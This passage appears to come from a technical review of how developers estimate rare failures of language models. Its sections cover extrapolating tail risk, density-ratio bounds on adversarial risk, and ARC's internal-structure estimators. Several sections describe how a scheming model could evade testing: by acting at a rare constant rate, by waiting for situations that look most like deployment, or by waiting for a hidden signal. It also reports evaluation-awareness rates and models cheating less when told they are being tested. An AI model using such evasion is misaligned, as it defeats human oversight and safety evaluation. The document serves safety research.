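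*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* includes a related test. The researchers estimated the risk of 30% of 7,725 queries and used the results to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first. Parulekar and Liu suggest that more precise estimates for individual queries could improve the longer forecasts too. More precise estimates would reduce errors in the ten scores, but the line could still be the wrong shape.

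### Forecasting power-seeking choices

The experiments on misaligned choices tested how Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales, medicine and education. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions, of which 41 tested for power-seeking, 33 for self-preservation and 33 for attempts to copy itself or important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help either analyzing its existing policies or creating new ones, and choosing to create new ones counts as power-seeking. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

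The line's worst-query forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. These errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. When the researchers combined the answers to ten randomly chosen questions, the two methods had similar errors. The line was much better at forecasting how often a system prompt would make the model choose the misaligned answer. It was typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal fit.

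These experiments show that the method can extrapolate a tendency that varies with ordinary instructions. They are weaker evidence of how an agent would act because, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match its behavior in open-ended situations. A scheming model would also have reason to pick the harmless answer whenever it recognized a test, which would lower all the scores the developer extrapolates from.

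The forecasts assume that queries come from a single distribution, that attackers do not adapt, and that the line stays straight far beyond the test. In the experiments, the deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, because Jones and colleagues needed to measure the true risk. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But a slight bend in the line, or a rare kind of query that the test missed, matters more the further the developer extrapolates.

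### A perfect forecast is usually exceeded

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes the errors of this method. It defines the forecast's target as the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Even a developer who knew this score exactly could not treat it as an upper bound for a deployment of *n* queries. Each query has a 1/*n* chance of exceeding it, so when *n* is large, at least one query does in about 63% of such deployments.

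To find a threshold that the worst query has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the developer has to extend the line to about 20 times the number of deployment queries. In the invented example, the developer would read off the value for one query in two million instead of one in 100,000, which raises the forecast from 0.7% to about 3.5%. The 3.5% figure is an upper bound only if the line is right.

Jones and colleagues' thresholds were too low 34% of the time, compared with the 63% expected of perfect thresholds, which suggests that their forecasts tended to be too high. They noticed the same tendency when they used the method to choose between two models for writing red-team queries, and the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

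### Why forecasts run high or low

Schwarzer and Niekum trace much of the overestimation to how the method assigns a rarity to each score. The method counts the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 score, but by luck it may be much rarer. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, only about one query in 1,800 exceeds it. The rarity assigned to the tenth-highest score is off by only about 5% on the same scale. Because the method treats the very highest scores as more common than they typically are, the forecast rises too fast.

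In the invented example, if the true tail were perfectly straight, the worst query's elicitation probability among 100,000 queries would typically be forecast at about 2.3%, when it would actually be about 1%. Schwarzer and Niekum argue against relying on this overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores in the fit, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. It would be better to correct the bias and add a deliberate margin. Estimating each score's rarity differently can remove the average bias, but the random error remains.

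The forecast can also be wrong because the tail is curved. It will be too high if very high scores become rare faster than the line implies, as they do when scores follow a normal distribution, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Extreme value theory doesn't rule out either error over a long extrapolation. A normal distribution is of the Gumbel type, for example, but its tail looks straight only over short stretches. The ten highest of 1,000 scores cover one factor of ten in rarity, so a developer may see no sign of a curve that causes a large error when forecasting scores 100 times rarer.

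### When the test misses a failure mode

The most dangerous error arises when deployment includes a rare kind of query that is absent from the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of including none of them, yet 100,000 deployment queries would include about ten. If each of those ten had a 50% elicitation probability, the worst-query risk would be at least 50% instead of the 0.7% in the example, and the aggregate risk would be about 99.9% instead of 9%. The ten highest test scores could still lie on a perfectly straight line, because they all came from ordinary queries.

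About 9% of tests would include one of these queries. Its score would be far above the other nine used to fit the line, which would then forecast a worst-query risk of almost 100%. That forecast might still be inaccurate, but the developer would at least know that something was wrong and could investigate the query. In the other tests, nothing would prompt an investigation.

Both sets of queries in this example come from the same distribution, so the developer has met Jones and colleagues' condition, but the test is too small to represent the distribution's rarest parts. The error can be even larger if the two distributions also differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard distance measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Adding one dangerous query to every 10,000 ordinary ones would hardly change the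 distribution, but it could determine the worst case.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found underprediction on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Their forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050, which was only about eight times larger.

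The result shows that the usual upward bias can't be counted on to keep forecasts conservative, though they may not be too low for every behavior. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If the scores of common queries contain little information about the scores of rare ones, a better way of fitting the line won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small set and a large set, which represent the test and deployment. After each split, they use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

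In an early version of the experiment, the model became more predictable by becoming more dangerous. The forecast error fell by a factor of about nine, but the highest probability of the unwanted behavior rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore lets a score influence training only when that would lower the score. It also penalizes changes to the model's ordinary behavior.

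In their first experiment, a password game, the developer's instructions contained a password that the model had to keep secret, and users tried to make the model reveal it. Most prompts were moderately effective, but 0.32% were much more effective. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum trained a small model on 33 passwords and evaluated it on seven others.

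Training reduced the squared forecast error on the new passwords by a factor of about 60, so a typical forecast went from being off by a factor of more than 50 to being off by a factor of less than two. Correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards or training the model directly to keep the secret reduced the squared error by a factor of six at most, and combining the two did no better. The highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, about as much as with direct training.

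The second experiment used simulated agents that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and a test of 96 layouts usually included none of these. The new training reduced the squared error 14-fold, while ordinary training to earn more reward reduced it 15-fold. After the researchers corrected both sets of forecasts for systematic error, the improvement was 52-fold with the new training and 26-fold with ordinary training. The new training also reduced the agent's worst losses more than ordinary training did.

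Schwarzer and Niekum designed both experiments so that the original forecasts would fail. They also tried a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible, using the toxic WildChat prompts. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the model had not trained on. The gain was much smaller than in the password game, but real users wrote these prompts.

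### Does the training weaken the evidence?

Training against a measure of risk can lower the measure without lowering the risk. In the password game, the score was the probability that the password would be the first word of the reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum warned about this problem and checked for it by sampling longer replies from larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first word, while the trained model leaked it in none.

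This is good evidence against the most obvious way of gaming the score, but even if the replies were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the leak rate of only about one in 2,700. If the scores are accurate, leaks are dozens of orders of magnitude rarer. A safety case based on those scores would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that they still measured leaking after the training. The first attempts to train on WildChat prompts show how this assumption can fail. The penalty for changing the model applied at the wrong point in the reply, and the models stopped producing normal answers.

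The training also affects the natural way to check an extrapolation, which is to forecast the results of a larger test from a smaller one. Success on this check is ordinarily some evidence that the tail is regular. After the training, it is weaker evidence about kinds of input that were absent from the training, because the model has been optimized to succeed on the check. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the training improved five forecasting methods it had not used, by factors of at least 153, so the model had learned more than how to suit one formula. However, these forecasts still used the same risk score and the same kinds of prompts.

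A developer who uses this training can preserve some independent evidence by reserving other measures of harm and other kinds of input for the final evaluation. Lowering the risk of real harm would be worthwhile even if the developer couldn't use the forecast to prove it. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests and can collect one large set of inputs for training. But the training can't easily fix the missed mode, because the model can only learn from rare inputs that are in the training set. To have a 95% chance of including even one query from the mode that makes up one in 10,000, the developer would have to score about 30,000 queries, and a query with an elicitation probability of 50% would then stand out without any forecast.

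## Whether probabilities from ordinary use bound adversarial risk

A low failure rate in ordinary use limits the risk from an attacker only if the attacker's inputs aren't too different from ordinary ones. The density ratio makes this condition precise. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in ordinary use, *A*(*x*) its probability under attack, and *e*(*x*) its elicitation probability. The failure rate in ordinary use, *p*, is the sum of *P*(*x*)*e*(*x*) over all inputs, and the failure rate under attack is the sum of *A*(*x*)*e*(*x*). If no input is more than *K* times likelier under attack than in ordinary use, every term in the second sum is at most *K* times the matching term in the first, so

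failure rate under attack ≤ *K* × *p*.

The chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs can't exceed the sum of the chances for each input, so it is at most *nKp*. The inputs don't have to be independent. The bound also covers an attacker who reads each reply before choosing the next input, as long as the ratio stays within *K* at every step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails on one in a billion ordinary inputs and will receive a million inputs. The upper bound on the chance of any failure is 0.001. If attackers can make some inputs 1,000 times more likely, the bound rises to 1 and is no longer informative.

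The failure rate under attack may be much lower than the bound. If the attacker uses only inputs that can occur in ordinary use, the rate is exactly *p* times the average density ratio of the inputs on which the system fails in ordinary use. Making an input a billion times more likely adds no risk if the system handles that input safely. But to use this average instead of the maximum, a developer would have to know which inputs cause failures.

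Without a limit on the ratio, there is no bound. Kaur describes the extreme case, in which harm occurs only on inputs that make up almost none of the test and almost all of the deployment. The test would then probably find no harm, even though the system fails on nearly every real use. She also compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison doesn't show how far the test prompts are from real attacks, because the public collection represents ordinary use. Average similarity scores also don't limit *K*, because one rare input can become far more likely while the averages barely change.

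### Long inputs make the ratio enormous

The density ratio for a language model's input is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Even if an attacker writes so naturally that no token is more than twice as likely, given the text before it, as it would be in ordinary use, the ratio over 100 tokens can reach 2^100, or about 10^30. Multiplying a failure rate of one in a billion by 10^30 gives an upper bound of 10^21, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

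To keep *K* at 1,000 over 100 tokens, each token could be at most about 7% more likely than usual. Over 1,000 tokens, the limit would be 0.7%. Anyone who deliberately writes a particular sentence far exceeds both limits.

Even with a ratio of 10^30, the system might be safe on every input the attacker could write, but the developer can't infer this from the ordinary failure rate.

### Random search and informed search

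The ratio *K* also measures how much an attacker knows. An attacker who draws inputs at random from ordinary use needs about 1/*p* tries to cause a failure, while one who knows an input that always triggers it needs one try. The table shows the range between these extremes for the same invented failure rate of one in a billion. Each yes-or-no fact that halves the inputs left to search can double *K*, so the second column gives the base-2 logarithm of *K*.

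| Largest density ratio, *K* | Yes-or-no facts needed | Highest failure rate per try | Fewest tries needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a billion | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 1 in a million | 1 million |
| 1 million | about 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | about 30 | 1 | 1 |

A failure can be extremely rare in ordinary use and still be easy for an adversary to cause. Suppose one occurs only when a prompt begins with two particular tokens in order, and that ordinary prompts begin with random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Only one ordinary prompt in 2.5 billion would cause the failure, but anyone who learned the two tokens could cause it immediately and tell others how.

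*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, suggests treating a red team as a random process that produces inputs and estimating the probability that this process finds a failure, even if it hasn't found one yet. The red team's inputs are probably closer to a real attacker's than ordinary inputs are, so *K* should be smaller. If the red team had a one-in-100-million chance of success per try, and no input were more than 100 times likelier to come from an attacker than from the red team, an attacker would have at most a one-in-a-million chance per try.

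The 100 is hard to justify. The Center's researchers point out that users may search for failures with more resources than the red team had, and that people often get around a model's safety training soon after its release.

They also consider adding random noise to the inputs. In the limit, every possible input has some chance of appearing, so *K* is finite, but it is still too large to give a useful bound. If all sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely, an attacker who chose one of them would make it about 10^470 times more likely.

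### When the model is the opponent

A scheming model doesn't choose its inputs, but it can respond differently to the same request in a test and in deployment. To do so, it must observe some difference between the two. If "input" covers everything the model observes, including dates, file names and tool outputs, identical inputs have the same elicitation probability in both settings.

The density-ratio bound therefore also applies to scheming models, with testing replacing ordinary use and deployment replacing the attack. If the mix of inputs is the same in both, *K* is 1 and the failure rate in deployment equals the rate in testing, whatever the model's aims. If some inputs occur only in deployment, *K* is infinite.

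### A model that acts at a small constant rate

A model that can't distinguish tests from deployment could still cause harm by acting rarely and at random. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center note that a model usually spends more time in deployment than in training. It could therefore act at a rate low enough to avoid exposure in training but high enough that it would likely cause harm eventually.

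Suppose the rate of harmful acts is one in 100,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would find no harmful acts about 90% of the time. Ten million uses would contain about 100 harmful acts if nobody stopped the model, and the chance of none would be practically zero.

Tail estimation is best suited to detecting this kind of scheming. Because the model behaves the same way in both settings, an accurate estimate of how often it acts harmfully in the test also applies to deployment. The estimate can be imprecise, since one that was ten times too low would still predict ten harmful acts in ten million uses. Sampling from an altered model could provide such an estimate, if that model produces the same kind of failure.

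### A model that sometimes mistakes a test for deployment

A deceptive model that tries to act catastrophically only in deployment will probably mistake some tests for deployment. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center argue that these mistakes would make it behave catastrophically in tests more often than a benign model. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign model is very unlikely to take one by accident. Testers could then detect the deceptive model without estimating its rate precisely, since they would only have to find that it sometimes takes such actions deliberately.

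This depends on how accurately the automated check identifies catastrophic actions. If the check wrongly flags harmless actions more often than the deceptive model makes mistakes, the two models will look alike. A deceptive model could also go undetected if it knew of harmful actions that the check can't recognize.

The size of the trace depends on how well the model recognizes tests and how cautious it is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured recognition in 12 models using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google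 scored higher than that company's older ones.

A model that scores 0.89 can still often mistake tests for real use. Suppose its ratings follow normal distributions with the same spread in tests and in real use. If it acted whenever a situation looked more like real use than a test, it would act in about 19% of tests, which testers could hardly miss.

But a patient model could wait for the 1% of real situations that looked most genuine. With the same score of 0.89, it would act in only about one test in 41,000, so it would have a 78% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. In a million real uses, it would act about 10,000 times, which is about 400 times its rate in testing. These numbers depend on the assumed shape of the distributions, and an average score is weak evidence about the extreme cases that a patient model would rely on.

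Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on models' ability to recognize tests unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked probably won't do so spontaneously. They acknowledge that this assumes honest answers, which nobody has verified. A scheming model would have a reason to hide this ability.

### A model that waits for a signal

The bound fails completely if the model waits for an input that never appears in the test. The Alignment Research Center's researchers imagine a model that expects to meet a particular input someday and plans to act only then. Testers who don't know about the input, or can't produce it, can't discover the plan from the model's behavior. The input might be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects somebody to solve eventually. Testers could check a solution but couldn't find one themselves.

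In this case the true probability of harm on the test inputs is zero, so an estimate of zero would be correct but useless for bounding adversarial risk. Neither larger samples nor reweighting could improve it.

The plan works only if the model keeps the same aim across separate conversations, the signal arrives, and the model recognizes it. Balesni and colleagues think that the most worrying scheming models would probably have such consistent goals, and that threats from less consistent models would be easier to contain. Developers can keep adding recent real inputs to their tests, but the signal could still appear in deployment first. The Alignment Research Center hopes to address this problem by building the model's knowledge of future inputs into the estimate.

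### One policy behind every test

Kaur gives a reason to doubt that many different tests would catch a scheming model that a single test would miss. If the model adopts a single policy whenever it recognizes a test, every test result depends on that policy. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then implies that all the results together can't contain more information about the model's safety than the policy does.

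Suppose that five evaluations each shift the odds toward safety by a factor of ten. If they were independent, together they would shift the odds by a factor of 100,000. But suppose that an unsafe model has a 50% chance of following the policy "behave well in every test" and that it recognizes all five as tests. The probability of five clean results from an unsafe model is then at least 50%, so the results can shift the odds by at most a factor of two. Someone who began with a 10% probability that the model was unsafe could not get below about 5.3%, however many more tests of the same kind they ran.

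The limit applies only to evidence that passes through the policy. A test the model doesn't recognize can still catch it, and so might a method that doesn't depend on its behavior. Balesni and colleagues, for instance, suggest looking inside a model for signs that it is trying to tell staged opportunities from real ones. Kaur offers the argument as a reason to think cleverer tests would still be subject to her limits on clean results, but says it isn't a proof.

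### How often models recognize tests

Models now recognize many tests, and measured rates of recognition have generally risen. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, published results from an experimental training run meant to improve a model's capabilities. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% early to 20.6% late in the run. The researchers judged awareness from the model's written reasoning.

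*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* also describes training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a written anti-scheming policy before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Stated awareness of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers think this awareness probably caused part of the improvement, and OpenAI warned that it could confound the results.

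o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of cases. Even if awareness of the test had prevented a covert action in every one of them, that would account for only about a third of the drop in covert actions. But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, so awareness could explain more of the drop.

Later measurements show much higher rates. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that each generation of models is better at detecting tests. It also describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models in a safety test with similar situations in logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The table lists their results alongside Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2.

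| Sign of recognition | Source | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a transcript as a test when asked | Williams and colleagues | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasons about the oversight process | Williams and colleagues | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Writes that it is in an alignment test | Williams and colleagues | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Writes that it is being tested | Infobae | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

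The third row covers only alignment tests. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because its real cases came from coding work chosen to resemble the test, not from all traffic. In those cases, the models mistook real work for a test up to 23.5% of the time. A scheming model that made this mistake would miss some of its opportunities to misbehave.

Researchers have also looked for signs that models recognize a test without saying so. According to cheema (2026) in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its automated audits using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic said little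 about whether this awareness made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much.

### Recognition can raise or lower the failure rate

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, but the direction varies. Developers therefore can't assume that the measured failure rate is too low, as they could if models always behaved better when they recognized a test.

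*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which, as expected, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. In a staged task that offered an opportunity to cheat, it cheated in 34% of runs. This rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

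On this one task, Fable 5.2's failure rate without the announcement was about five times its rate in the announced test. For Fable 5.1 the ratio was 1.1, so a correction factor measured on one model may be badly wrong for the next. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the model may have suspected a test even without the announcement.

Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite effect. All six models respected warnings less often in their test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this gap. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. A developer who had assumed that the models behaved better in the test than in real use, and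 raised the measured failure rate to compensate, would have made the estimate less accurate.

The study matched tests to real cases only approximately. It also concerns models that seem to have misread what their evaluators wanted, which isn't the same as hiding a harmful aim. A test that overestimates how often ordinary failures happen could still underestimate how often deliberate ones do.

### Tests built from real traffic

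The most direct way to make a test more like deployment is to build it from real use. For each of the three signs of recognition that Williams and colleagues measured, replayed conversations gave rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The model seemed to recognize conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions, which real conversations mostly lack. The false alarms in real use came largely from users who were testing the model themselves or asking for help with schoolwork.

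When the real rate of a type of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay also predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. On the types of misbehavior that a standard set of difficult prompts also covered, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

Agents are harder to replay because their inputs include whatever their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees and asked a second model to pick the real run from a pair. At first, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, the matching version of the code, a collection of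 past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result is impressive for ordinary failures, but it is weaker evidence about a model whose behavior depends on a rare sign of deployment. If one real run in 10,000 contained unmistakable proof of deployment, the 49.5% would change by only about 0.005 percentage points. A more capable model might also detect differences that the second model did not. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool replies can expose even a simulation based on real conversations.

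Li and colleagues found another possible clue. Every judge model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with a different model didn't remove the difference. Williams and colleagues' recognition test avoided this problem because GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older one began, and it might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies, though this is less likely if the two models have similar styles.

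Developers have begun to routinely check their tests against real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and during deployment. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training. Beam's developers caution that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

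Realistic surroundings can't always make a test convincing. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected transcripts of the institute's own use of a coding agent so they could separate suspicion caused by the test environment from suspicion caused by the task. They conclude that suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in deployment. A model could reasonably suspect that any such task is a test. Replay can therefore make *K* small for ordinary conversations but leave it large for the tasks that matter most in a control safety case.

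### Where a limit on the ratio can come from

The case for using ordinary failure rates to bound adversarial risk is strongest when the developer controls the inputs. Consider a hypothetical system that accepts only 1,000 different requests, each of which makes up at least one in 10,000 ordinary uses. An attacker who always sends the same request makes that request at most 10,000 times more likely than in ordinary use. If the system fails once in a billion ordinary uses, the attacker's chance of causing a failure is at most one in 100,000 per use, or 1% over a thousand uses. This bound holds whatever the attacker knows, although with so few requests the developer could also test each one separately.

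Developers can get a similar guarantee against a scheming model if they can keep it from telling the two settings apart. For example, they could use early deployment as the test. If the first 100,000 real uses are a random sample of all the uses to come, *K* is 1 and developers don't need to simulate deployment. If none of those uses produced a failure, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at about three in 100,000. But any failure in the sample causes real harm, and the sample stops being representative if the model can see the date or can tell how widely its developer has deployed it.

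Critics of such bounds can reply that developers can't establish a limit on *K* by sampling. Suppose that one deployment input in ten million contains a signal that never occurs in tests. A developer who compared a million inputs from each setting would have about a 90% chance of missing the signal, but one occurrence would be enough to trigger a model that misbehaves only when the signal is present. Showing that no such input exists is as hard as showing that a failure is rare, because a sample can easily miss rare events. The limit has to come from the system's design, such as restrictions on what can reach the model.

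Free-form text and open-ended agent work offer few such restrictions. An attacker can study a released system for months after testing ends, and a deployed model can observe events that happened after testing. If either knows more about deployment than the testers did, even a perfect estimate of the ordinary failure rate does not bound the adversarial risk. Control evaluations therefore rely on a red team instead.

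## Estimating rare failures from a model's internal structure

A red team can report only the failures it causes, and importance sampling has to produce some failures before it can weight them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to use a model's internal computation to estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, without having to find an input on which it does so.

### A catastrophe detector and a product of probabilities

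In ARC's setup, a model *M* proposes an action *M*(*x*) for each input *x*, and a catastrophe detector *C* outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to know the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* comes from a given distribution. ARC assumes that running the detector on every action in deployment would take too many resources, since otherwise the developer could block whatever the detector flagged.

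Nobody yet knows how to build a good detector. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted model, which could spend longer on each action than the stronger model did, question that model about its proposal, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand. If the detector is a neural network, it and the model it checks form one larger network that outputs 0 or 1.

ARC gives an example of how someone might estimate a probability far too small to sample. Suppose the detector converts each action into a list of numbers and flags it only if it is too large in 20 specific directions at once. An analyst looks inside the model and finds a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that drives each direction. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is

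(1/100)^20 = 10⁻⁴⁰.

Suppose a failure occurs only when 20 of a model's features are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of failure is the product of their rates, 10⁻⁴⁰. No test could observe an event that rare, but 10,000 ordinary samples would measure each rate well enough to estimate the product to within a factor of two or three. If a single cause activated all 20 features together, however, the true probability would be 1%, or 10³⁸ times the estimate. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding such shared causes.

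### Passing a distribution through the layers

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. ARC's illustrative method starts with a description of the input distribution and uses it to approximately describe the first layer's activations. It then uses that description to approximate the second layer's activations, and so on. The description of the last layer gives a probability that the output is 1.

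The simplest version describes every layer by a normal distribution, so it tracks only the average of each activation and how pairs of activations vary together. Its estimates can be badly wrong in the tails. Many networks use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a standard normal variable passes through ReLU, the result has a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. It exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 times, but a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 4 only about once in 2.9 billion. The estimate is about 90,000 times too low after a single step. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) reports a similar problem with real language models, where a normal distribution fitted to the models' output scores did not capture the tails.

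Another version describes each layer as a sum of features that switch on independently. ARC would choose the features that best reproduce the layer's overall activity. The method could leave out a feature that represents lethality, because that feature might be almost useless for describing ordinary inputs but essential for predicting a catastrophe. ARC regards finding a better criterion as a major open question.

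### Why ARC considers this method flawed

ARC considers layer-by-layer modeling fundamentally flawed, but presents it because it is easy to explain. One flaw is that the method discards information about how the network computed each number. Suppose *h* is a complicated function that looks random and equals 1 on half of all inputs. The first layer computes *h*(*x*) and passes it on together with *x*. The second layer computes *h*(*x*) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%.

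The approximation can't represent the complicated relationship between *x* and *h*(*x*), so it treats the stored and recomputed values as independent coin flips, which match half the time. The resulting estimate of 0.5 is off by a factor of two, and such errors can multiply. If a catastrophe required passing 40 checks of this kind, each with a different function, the method would estimate its probability at about one in a trillion even though it was certain to happen. To avoid this, an estimator would have to analyze all the layers together and detect that two of them perform the same computation.

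The other flaw would remain even then. In a real run, the activations in different layers are always consistent with each other, because a single input caused them all. If a network checks for this consistency, it never finds an error. But an approximation that allows combinations no input could cause will predict that the network sometimes does, and the estimate could then be wrong by any amount.

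If the approximation rules out every impossible combination, it describes some real distribution of inputs, so it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only if a catastrophic input really exists. ARC imagines a function on *N* possible inputs that is equally likely to output 1 on exactly one input or on none. It is computationally infeasible to determine which is the case. A sensible estimate of the probability of a 1 is 1/(2*N*), but a method restricted to possible combinations would generally have to give an estimate of zero. ARC concludes that good estimates might have to come from summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, that need not correspond to any possible distribution.

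### Exact estimation is computationally hard

A more general objection to this approach is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem. A standard example is estimating the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must be true. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can even approximate this share for every such formula.

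ARC replies that a reasonable guess is often possible. A clause with three different variables rules out one of the eight possible combinations of their values, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. For a formula with three clauses, treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or about 67%. In ARC's example, 62.5% of assignments actually satisfy the formula.

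The guess gets worse when the formula has structure. If 20 clauses all contain the same variable without a "not", setting that variable to true satisfies all of them. At least 50% of assignments therefore satisfy those clauses, but multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 6.9%. An estimator that accounts for the repeated variable can correct most of the error without solving the formula.

Rough estimates may also be enough to detect a deceptive model if, as ARC expects, it would act catastrophically far more often than a benign one. Suppose, for illustration, that a benign model would take a catastrophic action by accident with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, while a deceptive one would mistake a test for deployment and take such an action with probability 10⁻⁹. An estimator that could be wrong by a factor of 10¹⁰ in either direction would still distinguish them, because its estimate would be at most 10⁻³⁰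 for the benign model and at least 10⁻¹⁹ for the deceptive one.

This argument is sound if the error has a known limit. A developer could even use such an estimator to support a limit of one in 100 million by requiring an estimate below 10⁻¹⁸. But the repeated-computation example shows that missing one piece of structure can cause an error of any size, so the developer would need reason to think the estimator had found all the structure that matters.

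ARC hopes to get that reason from the training process. For a logical formula chosen at random, the average number of solutions across random formulas is a sensible estimate of how many it has. If a training process chose the formula because it had many solutions, that estimate would be far too low. But the process must have used some information to choose it, and did so in a feasible amount of time, so an estimator that followed the process could use the same information.

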